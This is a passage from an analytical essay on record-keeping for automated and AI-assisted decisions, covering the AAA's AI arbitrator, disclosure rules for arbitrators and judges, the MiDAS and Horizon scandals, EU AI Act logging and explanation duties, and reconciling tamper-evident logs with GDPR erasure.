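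A losing party who suspects that the arbitrator approved the model's draft without properly reviewing it will have little evidence beyond the final award. On request and at a party's expense, the AAA will copy case documents on its platform, unless it considers them privileged or confidential. The rules do not require it to keep the model's drafts, the model version, or the arbitrator's edits. They also bar the parties from calling the arbitrator or any AAA employee as a witness.

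The association seems to look at the edits itself. AAA-ICDR's *Practical Exposure to AI* (2026), a presentation to the UN's trade law commission, lists human edits and tests on completed cases among the association's ways of checking accuracy. According to the presentation, the association chose a narrow range of cases so that it could predict and audit the results. The association's benchmark is "human parity", which seems reasonable, though a model that matches past arbitrators may also repeat their mistakes.

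Travers Smith, another law firm, says parties would want to know in each case whether the human confirmed or overturned the model's decision. The association could publish how often arbitrators change the outcome each year without breaching anyone's confidence. But a figure of 2% could mean either that the drafts are good or that the arbitrators aren't reading them closely. To tell these apart, the association could occasionally give arbitrators a test case with a deliberate error in the draft and count how many notice, much as the photo judge's operator could mix in control photos.

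Individual cases need a record too. The platform could commit to the model's draft when the arbitrator first opens it, then to the signed award, and give both commitments to the parties. If a party later challenged the award, a judge could order the association to disclose the draft, then compare it with the award. The American Arbitration Association's *AAA Blockchain Efforts Redefine Document Integrity in ADR Cases* describes a service, built with Integra Ledger, that registers contracts and evidence on a blockchain, so the association already has a partner that could do this for drafts.

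Evidence from live cases is scarce. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that the American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator had not produced an award by March 2026, partly because both sides have to consent. The association advertises cases that finish 20% to 25% faster and cost at least 35% less. These figures probably don't describe real disputes, because they also appear in the association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*, which is dated three weeks before the launch and attributes them to early testing.

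### What arbitrators and judges have to disclose

Most arbitrators who use an AI model do so privately, with a general-purpose tool. Mayer Brown advises them to keep a clear record of how they used it, for their own protection. Bodies that issue guidance agree that an arbitrator may not delegate the decision to a model, but they differ on what the parties should be told about any use of AI.

| Guidance | What the parties or the public should learn |
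|---|---|
| Silicon Valley Arbitration and Mediation Center, 2024 | Disclosure is not generally necessary and depends on the case |
| Stockholm Chamber of Commerce, 2024 | It encourages tribunals to disclose AI use in researching or applying facts and law |
| AAA-ICDR guidance for arbitrators, 2025 | Arbitrators should disclose AI use that materially affects the process or their reasoning |
| Chartered Institute of Arbitrators, 2025 | It encourages arbitrators to consult the parties first, and to refrain if they disagree |
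| Judges in England and Wales, 2025 | Judges generally need not describe the research or preparation behind a judgment |
| California's standard for judges, 2025 | Judges should consider disclosure when AI creates content for the public |

The AAA-ICDR's test lets arbitrators decide whether to disclose, though they have the most to lose from disclosing. The Quebec arbitrator believed that his tool had not altered the substance of his reasoning, so he might have concluded in good faith that he had nothing to disclose.

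The Silicon Valley guidelines call for the least disclosure but give the best description of a useful record. Where disclosure is appropriate, they suggest disclosing the tool's name, version and settings, a short account of how the arbitrator used it, and the complete prompt with its output. With those details, a reviewer could have resolved the disagreement over what the Quebec arbitrator asked for.

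In July 2025 the High Court of Kerala, in India, adopted a policy for the state's district courts that bars judges from using AI to reach findings or decide a case. Courts must also keep a detailed audit of every use of AI, including the tool used and how a person verified the result. This is a much better starting point than a duty to disclose whatever seems material, because the court makes the entry before anyone complains. Its weakness is that courts record their own conduct. The policy limits them to approved tools, so an auditor could ask the suppliers for their usage logs and look for sessions that the court never recorded. But neither record would show a judge's use of a personal account on a phone.

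Two cases in the United States show that judges need such records too. In July 2025 the federal judges Julien Neals and Henry Wingate each withdrew a ruling after lawyers pointed out serious errors, such as made-up quotations. In letters published by Senator Charles Grassley that October, the judges said an intern had used ChatGPT in one case and a law clerk had used Perplexity in the other. Wingate's court replaced the faulty order and took the original off the public docket. A public log of rulings would have kept both versions and recorded when the order changed.

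### Why deliberation is confidential

Judges and arbitrators have good reasons to object to the obvious remedy of publishing every draft and every prompt. The Quebec judgment repeats an observation by the province's Court of Appeal that decision-makers often discover a first impression was wrong only when they try to write the reasons for it. If they expect the losing party to read their early drafts, they have a reason not to write them, or not to depart from them. Members of a three-person panel would also be slower to raise doubts about a colleague's view.

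Secrecy also protects the result. If drafts were open, a party that lost narrowly would search them for a sentence in its favour and start a second dispute over it, although arbitration is supposed to end the dispute. The rule against discussing a case with outsiders is meant to ensure that the award reflects only the arbitrators' opinions.

That last reason counts against secrecy when the draft came from a model, because a supplier's output is not the arbitrator's private thinking, at least until the arbitrator adopts it. Sheehan adds that a decision-maker who enters confidential material into an AI tool may breach the secrecy of deliberation. It would be odd if the same secrecy then prevented the parties from finding out that this had happened.

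In a 1992 case about a Quebec social benefits tribunal, the Supreme Court of Canada held that a tribunal's deliberations are normally secret, but that secrecy can be lifted when a party has valid reasons to believe the process was unfair. A similar rule would work for arbitrators who use AI. The parties would always learn which tool the arbitrator used and for what task. The arbitrator would keep the prompts and drafts in a sealed, tamper-evident record, which a judge could read in private if a party showed real grounds for suspicion, such as a false citation. But an arbitrator who hides the use of AI altogether would leave no such record, and the parties may never find grounds to ask for one.

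### MiDAS: accusations without reasons

Public agencies have used software to decide cases for much longer than arbitrators have, and on a much larger scale. In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which looked for fraud by comparing claimants' reports with their employers' records. It followed programmed rules and used no language model.

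One rule spread earnings evenly across a quarter. Suppose a worker earned $6,000 in the first six weeks of a quarter, lost the job, and claimed benefits for the remaining seven. The software could divide the $6,000 reported by the employer by thirteen weeks and treat the worker as having earned about $460 a week while claiming to be unemployed.

The system then sent the worker a questionnaire. A 2019 federal appeals court ruling, *Cahoo v. SAS*, describes the claimants' account of what followed. Among other things, the agency asked workers whether they had intentionally given false information, without explaining why it suspected them. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped checking once their benefits ended. Anyone who did not answer within ten days could receive an automatic finding of fraud. The penalty was up to four times the disputed benefits, on top of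 repayment, and the agency could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

The agency reviewed its findings of fraud from October 2013 to August 2015 and announced the results in August 2017.

| How the agency made the finding | Findings reviewed | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Some involvement by staff | 22,589 | 44% |
| All | 62,784 | 70% |

An earlier review of 22,427 findings made by software alone had put the error rate at 93%. The 2017 figures don't depend on who complained, as overturn rates for content moderation do, because the agency reviewed the findings from the whole period. They are therefore close to a true error rate, although the agency was reviewing its own work.

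In the second row, where staff were involved, the error rate was roughly half as high, but more than four findings in ten were still wrong. That is a warning for any system that relies on a human reviewer. Staff involvement varied from case to case, and the cases that reached staff may have differed from the rest, so the difference between the two rows isn't an exact measure of what staff contributed.

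Sealing the records more securely would not have helped these claimants, because the false accusations were in the original records, which nobody had altered. A second account would have helped a great deal, and it already existed in the employers' weekly payrolls and the workers' pay slips. Wider access to the records would have helped at the lowest cost. If the notice had listed the weeks in question, the earnings the software had assigned to each, and the employer's figure, the worker in the example could have replied with a single pay slip. Sending the notice to a current address would have mattered as much as its contents.

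The agency stopped making fully automated findings of fraud in 2015 and later refunded about $21 million. In 2022 Michigan's Supreme Court ruled that claimants could sue the state for damages over violations of their constitutional right to due process. The state agreed to a $20 million settlement that October, nine years after the system's launch.

### Horizon: sealed records of false shortfalls

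The British Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system run by Fujitsu, in 1999. Self-employed subpostmasters ran most local branches, and their contracts made them responsible for missing money. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office demanded that the subpostmaster repay it and often prosecuted. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that involved Horizon evidence, and the Post Office itself prosecuted about 700 of them.

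Fujitsu kept an audit copy of the transactions from each branch and sealed the files with checksums. Its standard witness statements for prosecutions explained how staff recomputed the checksums before extracting the data. As far as anyone has shown, the seals worked as designed, but they protected whatever Horizon had recorded, including errors caused by its own faults.

In December 2019, in *Bates v Post Office*, Mr Justice Fraser found that bugs in the Post Office's Horizon system had caused false shortfalls in branch accounts. He also found that Fujitsu staff could insert, edit or delete branch data remotely without the subpostmaster's knowledge. The Post Office had denied for years that this was possible. In the older version of Horizon, staff could add a transaction that looked as if someone at the branch had made it, and the audit copy would then contain that transaction, correctly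 sealed.

The subpostmasters had little chance to discover any of this. Fujitsu held the full audit data, and the Post Office had to request an extract for each case. Its contract covered a limited number of extracts each year, and in many prosecutions it never asked for one. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, was convicted of theft by a jury in 2010 and sent to prison while pregnant. Before her conviction, she had sought much more data than she received.

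Around the time of her trial, Post Office and Fujitsu staff discussed a bug that had caused errors in the accounts of about 60 branches. Their notes, which Fraser quoted, list possible remedies. One was for Fujitsu to write a correcting entry into the branch's account, but staff noted that this might lead to questions about tampering. They also noted the possible effect on legal cases if the bug became widely known. Fujitsu also kept a log of known errors, which the Post Office resisted disclosing even during the *Bates* litigation.

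In 2013, Simon Clarke, a barrister acting for the Post Office, advised that Fujitsu's main expert witness had failed to mention bugs he knew about. In a second advice, Clarke wrote that he had heard of an instruction to shred the minutes of a regular meeting about Horizon's faults. The Court of Appeal cited both advices when it quashed 39 convictions in April 2021.

Better sealing of the branch accounts would not have protected Misra. Sealing the minutes and the error log would have been more useful, because those were the records someone had a motive to destroy. If Fujitsu had sent the hash of each week's minutes to an outside body, a court could at least have seen which weeks were missing.

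A second set of records would have helped more. Banks, the national lottery and other companies whose business passed through the branches kept their own figures, and comparing these with Horizon's would have revealed some false shortfalls. This check works less well for stamps and cash, because there might be no outside company with matching figures. Recording every remote session in a log that Fujitsu could not edit would have covered the rest, since a defendant could have asked for the records of all access to the branch on the day the money disappeared.

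Wider access to Horizon's error log would probably have changed the most trials. Each subpostmaster either heard from the helpline that nobody else had the problem or knew of no one else who did. The log would have shown a defence lawyer that Horizon could create false shortfalls, even if it didn't prove that this had happened in the client's branch.

Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland with a special Act in May 2024, and Scotland passed its own Act. By mid-2025 the government had paid more than £1 billion in redress. The public inquiry published the first volume of its report in July 2025 and concluded that at least 13 people may have killed themselves because of the scandal.

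### The presumption that computers work

A change in English law made these prosecutions easier. Under a 1984 statute, a prosecutor who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repeal in 1997. It thought the test was hard to meet for complex systems and unlikely to catch the errors that mattered, most of which would be obvious or would come from the data people entered. Parliament's repeal took effect in 2000, and courts have since presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it wasn't.

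A defendant needs only to raise a real doubt about the machine's reliability, and the prosecutor then has to prove that it was reliable. But in practice, whoever runs the machine holds the evidence that could raise the doubt. Misra could say that the figures were wrong, but the other side held the error log and the notes about the 60 branches.

Marshall, Christie and colleagues (2021), a group of lawyers and computer scientists, propose in *Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence* that anyone relying on a computer record should first disclose the system's list of known faults, its security audits, and evidence of how the operator manages errors and changes. If those documents showed problems, the operator would have to prove that none had affected the record. This seems better than returning to the 1984 rule, under which a prosecutor could often satisfy the court with a certificate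 from someone responsible for the computer.

Between January and April 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on reforming the presumption that computers work correctly. It concentrated on evidence that software generates, such as the shortfalls Horizon reported, rather than text messages or photographs that a device merely stores. This distinction is sensible because requiring an error log for every text message would make many cases impractical to hear. The presumption was still the law in England and Wales at the end of 2025.

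A model's ruling counts as generated under that distinction, but the proposed disclosure would also need to include the photo judge's error rate on control photos. A list of known bugs could be empty, since the software can run exactly as its makers intended while the model calls a pickup a car. A court would need the error rate before it could say what "working correctly" meant.

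## What the law requires to be kept and deleted

An arbitrator, agency or company can show how it used a model only if somebody kept a record. The EU's 2024 AI Act requires such records for some AI systems, but EU data protection law can require the same company to delete much of what it kept.

### Which systems must keep logs

The Act's logging rules apply to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including hiring, credit scoring, public benefits, policing, courts and similar work in alternative dispute resolution. Annex I lists product laws, such as those on medical devices and lifts, and covers AI used for safety in the products they regulate. A tool that ranks job applicants is therefore high-risk, and the American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator probably would be if European parties used it. The photo judge is harder to classify. Shopping agents and a platform's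 nudity filter are not listed, although platforms have their own duties to give reasons.

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires a high-risk system to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events". The recorded events must help people identify risks, monitor the system after its sale and oversee its operation. The article sets minimum contents for these records only for remote biometric identification, such as a face search in a crowd: the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result.

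Article 19 requires providers, the companies that develop these systems, to keep the logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the systems. Both duties cover only logs under the company's control, and other laws, especially data protection laws, can change the period. Banks and other regulated financial firms keep the logs with the records that financial law already requires.

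*Article 86* of the EU AI Act gives people the right to have a deployer explain the AI system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. The right applies when the deployer relied on the output of an Annex III system, other than one for critical infrastructure, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on the person. The person must also consider that the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

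*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the logging duties, citing late technical standards as one reason.

| Duty | Annex III uses, such as hiring | Annex I products |
|---|---|---|
| Logging and keeping logs (Articles 12, 19 and 26) | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Explanation (Article 86) | 2 August 2026 | Does not apply |

The date for Article 86 follows from FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), which shows that the Omnibus did not change the Act's general starting date. But the right may have little effect yet. Under the text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems already in use before the postponed date only if the systems' design changes significantly from that date on. Read literally, this also exempts every employer now using a hiring tool from Article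 86, though a court might read the exemption more narrowly.

The exemption has no general end date. An employer that installs a tool in November 2027 and never redesigns it may never have to keep logs under the Act. But providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The Commission can also limit the logging duties for Annex I products where product law gives equivalent protection.

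### What Article 12 leaves open

Suppose an employer's new tool ranks an applicant 41st of 60, and a recruiter interviews the top ten. The log of that ranking could be an ordinary file that the employer can edit, because Article 12 doesn't require hashes, signatures or outside copies. The tool can write the whole log itself. If the log is held by a hosting company that neither the provider nor the employer controls, it is unclear whether anyone must keep it.

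Deployers must tell people when they are subject to a high-risk system, so the applicant should learn about the tool. Article 86 entitles the applicant to an explanation but not to the log. An employer could answer with the rank and the cut-off, and the applicant would have no way to check either. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. That seems the right purpose, but an effective challenge takes evidence as well as a description.

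Zhao also points out that Article 12 does not specify which records would settle a particular claim. A log that helps a provider spot a malfunction might omit what a rejected applicant needs, such as the text the tool extracted from the CV.

The log may also show little about the recruiter. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors are insufficient where people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation and weak oversight. Even when staff took part, 44% of Michigan's fraud findings were wrong, which supports this concern. A log entry of "reviewed by staff" would not show whether the reviewer opened the pay records.

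### Standards and internet drafts

Technical standards could fill some of these gaps. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standards project on AI system logging, covers what logging systems should be able to do and how to structure the information. The draft European standard prEN 18229-1 covers logging, transparency and human oversight. Companies that follow a European standard can be legally presumed to comply with the Act, but only after the Commission has published a reference to the finished standard.

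The IETF has two relevant drafts of very different standing. AIMS comes from WIMSE, an IETF working group on how programs prove their identity to one another. The group has adopted the draft, which can still change. AIMS requires tamper-evident audit records, intended to let people reconstruct an agent's behaviour and permissions afterwards, but it binds only those who choose to implement it. Zhao finds that the draft's seven minimum fields include the action an agent requested but not details such as the recipient, so a compliant log could show that an agent sent an e-mail but not to whom.

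The other draft, Sharif's *Agent Audit Trail* (2026), specifies a hash-chained log format for agents. The IETF's page for its first version lists it as an individual submission with no sign of consensus. The same is true of the agent drafts related to SCITT.

Sharif's format covers some of what Article 12 omits. For high-risk systems, the format says the log must contain an authorization record before an agent moves money or changes anything outside itself. In deployments with stronger identity checks, it says a component other than the agent should write the log. Sharif argues that such a component has no incentive to omit anything, but if the component is a gateway that the operator runs, the operator's incentives still apply.

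The draft is unreliable on the law. Its August version came out three weeks after the Omnibus postponed high-risk logging, but still gives August 2026 as the start date. It also wrongly attributes the six-month minimum to Article 12, and describes ISO/IEC 24970 as a standard on life-cycle processes, which is the subject of ISO/IEC 5338.

### Deleting an entry from a sealed log

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can ask a company to erase their personal data, for instance when the company no longer needs it. The company can refuse if it must keep the data by law or needs it for legal claims. During the six months, the employer can probably refuse to erase the applicant's log entry. After that, it needs another reason to keep the entry.

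If the log is a hash chain and entry 5 contains the applicant's CV and score, deleting the entry breaks the chain. An auditor would see the same break if the employer had deleted the entry to hide discrimination. Companies can avoid breaking the chain in several ways, but each leaves some trace of the deleted data.

| Method | What the company deletes | What remains | What a reviewer can still check |
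|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment in the log, text elsewhere | The text and the secret random value | The commitment, its place and its date | That an entry existed |
| Encrypted text in the log | The key | The encrypted text | That an entry existed |
| Tombstone | The entry | The old hash, the date, the type of action and a stated reason | That the company deleted an entry |
| Limited retention | Every entry in an expired part of the log | The signed root | Any entry that someone else kept with its proof |

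Commitments are the cleanest of these methods, because the chain covers the commitment and never needs repair when the text is deleted. The company still has to find and delete every copy of the text and the random value, including backups. Other fields can also identify the applicant, so deleting the text achieves very little if the log still shows a name beside the commitment.

Deleting a key makes the encrypted text unreadable only if no other key can decrypt it. In the design by Bindschaedler and colleagues, an applicant's text would still be readable after their own key was destroyed if the key for the whole batch survived.

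Sharif's solution is for the company to replace entry 5 with a tombstone, a short notice that it deleted the entry on a certain date under the GDPR. The notice has a different hash, so it also carries the old one, which checking software uses to accept the break. But the software can't verify the stated reason, so an employer could delete an embarrassing entry and label it a privacy deletion. The employer could also change the date, because nothing ties the notice's other fields to the old hash. An auditor might catch false privacy deletions by comparing the number of tombstones with the number of erasure requests.

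Sharif also recommends that a tombstone keep a plain hash of the deleted content if the original record had one, and considers this safe because nobody can reverse the hash. But if the content is guessable, such as a standard rejection letter with a score, someone can hash likely versions until one matches. The same was true of the photo judge's refund line.

A company can limit retention without breaking a log by starting a new one each month, deleting each old one when its retention period ends, and keeping only its final signed root. This also deletes entries that a late claimant would have wanted.

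### The European guidance on blockchains

The conflict is worse on a public blockchain, where thousands of strangers hold copies. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together national data protection authorities, adopted the final version of its *Guidelines on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026) on 7 July. According to PPC Land's *EDPB forces blockchain firms to avoid storing personal data on chain* (2026), the general rule is to avoid putting personal data on a blockchain if doing so conflicts with data protection principles. A wallet address counts as personal data if someone can link it to a person.

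The EDPB accepts that storing something on the chain is occasionally necessary and compares ways to do it. The industry association Bitkom (2025) asked whether encrypting data and then destroying the key counts as deletion. The guidelines treat this as temporary, because the data become readable again if someone breaks the algorithm. The flaws that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December make such a break less hypothetical. A hash made with a secret random value is still personal data under the guidelines, and a plain hash is generally too weak for a public chain.

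The EDPB is most favourable to a commitment that hides its contents perfectly. Once the company deletes the data and the random value, such a commitment is useless to anyone. The usual design with a 128-bit random value doesn't quite meet this description. For a 256-bit hash and a random value of n bits, the number of random values that fit any given text is about

```
2^n / 2^256
```

With n = 128 this is far below one, so only the true text is likely to fit, and someone with unlimited computing power could find it by trying every possibility. With n = 512, about 2^256 random values fit every possible text, so even unlimited computing power could not reveal which text was real. The change adds 48 bytes per commitment. The scheme's hiding is near-perfect at best and assumes that the hash function spreads its outputs evenly, so a regulator might still want a scheme with a formal proof. A commitment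 that hides perfectly also has more than one possible opening, so only the difficulty of finding another one stops the operator from later claiming a different text.

Most commercial systems could avoid the question by publishing only the root of each batch. The root of a batch of 100 rulings reveals practically nothing about any of them, but the root of a batch with one ruling is that ruling's hash, so batches need padding during quiet periods.

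If a company receives an erasure request for data that can't be deleted from a blockchain, it has to make the data effectively anonymous, which includes erasing any off-chain data that could identify the person. For corrections, a later transaction can mark an earlier one as cancelled. Withdrawing a rating under ERC-8004 works this way, but the old rating remains linked to the seller's wallet, which would be a problem if the seller is an identifiable individual.

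Smart contracts can also make automated decisions in the GDPR's sense. People then have a right to contest the decision and to have a human intervene, even after the contract has paid out. ERC-8183 gives a rejected seller no way to do either. A $200 refund may not affect anyone significantly enough for this rule to apply, but losing a month's income probably would.

The EDPB prefers permissioned blockchains, where an authority controls who takes part, because they make it easier to tell who is responsible. It kept this position after hearing objections in its consultation (EDPB, 2026). According to Slaughter and May's *EDPB finalises guidelines on GDPR and blockchain*, very little changed from the 2025 draft, and the EDPB does not accept blockchain technology as an excuse for breaking the law. This strengthens the case for keeping disputed judgments in an ordinary transparency log with outside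 witnesses, because an operator can divide such a log into parts and delete them on schedule.

### What a claimant may see

The rejected applicant would like to see the log entry, the tool's instructions, the cut-off, and the entries for the other 59 applicants. The provider will object that the instructions are a trade secret and that publishing them would help people game the tool. The other applicants have a privacy interest in their CVs and scores.

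These objections are weak when applied to the applicant's own entry, which is mostly the applicant's data. The GDPR already gives people a right to a copy of their personal data and, for decisions made solely by software, to meaningful information about the logic involved. Article 86 of the AI Act applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the right, so it probably matters most for decisions like this one, where a recruiter acted on the tool's ranking.

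The instructions and the cut-off are harder. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of an Austrian customer who was refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. It held that the company that ran the check had to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied. If the company claims that this would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the competing interests. A similar procedure would suit sealed logs. The judge could check the opened entries against the published root, and the applicant would learn the result without seeing the other CVs.

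Comparing an applicant with the other 59 would reveal discrimination, but one applicant can rarely demand that comparison. The Omnibus offers an indirect way to get the records. Under its amended text, as the Future of Life Institute reproduces it, a public body that protects fundamental rights, such as an equality body, can request documentation through the authority that supervises AI systems. That authority can get the documentation from the provider or deployer if necessary. If each applicant's record had a separate commitment, the employer could hand over scores and relevant characteristics without names.

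An applicant may get less from a complaint to the Commission's AI Office, which supervises some systems directly. The company under investigation has a right to see the file, subject to other people's business secrets, but the amendments don't give complainants the same right. The AI Office must also use the information it collects only for the purposes of the Act, which seems to rule out passing the log to an applicant who is suing for damages.

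### When the log expires before the dispute

Suppose that in January 2028 an AI company launches a hiring tool built on its own model. The AI Office supervises the company because it made both the model and the tool.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 March 2028 | The tool ranks the applicant 41st, and the employer sends a rejection |
| 1 September 2028 | The six-month minimum ends, and the provider and the employer delete their logs |
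| 1 November 2028 | The applicant learns that the tool marked down people with career gaps, asks the employer for an explanation and complains to the AI Office |
| 1 March 2033 | The AI Office's five-year period for fining the provider ends, if the infringement happened only on the day of the ranking |

Both deletions may have been lawful. Article 86 has no deadline, so the employer still owes an explanation in November, but it would have to rely on whatever is left in the recruiter's files. The AI Office can order a company to retain data, but that doesn't recover data the company deleted in September. For the last four and a half years of the five-year period, the AI Office could fine the provider but could not see what the tool did to this applicant. If the infringement continued because the provider kept selling the faulty tool, the five years would start only when the infringement ended,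 so the gap would be even longer.

The applicant could argue that six months was too short, because logs must be kept for a period appropriate to the system's purpose. The Future of Life Institute's text of Article 19 does not mention appeals or limitation periods, so it does not settle the question. Six months is enough for some disputes, such as a challenge to a Quebec arbitration award, which a party must file within three months. Sharif recommends twelve months for high-risk systems, which would have preserved the log in this example, but not for an applicant who found out in the second year.

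Payment records are usually kept longer. PPC Land reports that EU anti-money-laundering rules require identification and transaction data to be kept for at least five years after the business relationship ends. In the photo case, an escrow service subject to those rules might still be able to prove that $200 went back to the buyer long after the judge's operator had lawfully deleted the 200 findings that explained why.

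Keeping every applicant's CV for five years would be excessive when only a few eventually complain. A company could instead keep logs for a shorter time and suspend deletion of an entry as soon as the person it concerns objects. The GDPR already lets people ask a company to keep data that it no longer needs but that they need for a legal claim. Few people would think to ask, so the rejection letter should say when the data will be deleted and how to prevent that.

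Freezing doesn't help an applicant who suspects nothing until month eight. The employer could attach the log entry to the rejection letter, along with the random value for its commitment, an inclusion proof and the signed tree head. These take up a few kilobytes. After the employer deletes its log and the 59 other CVs, the applicant can still prove what the entry contained.
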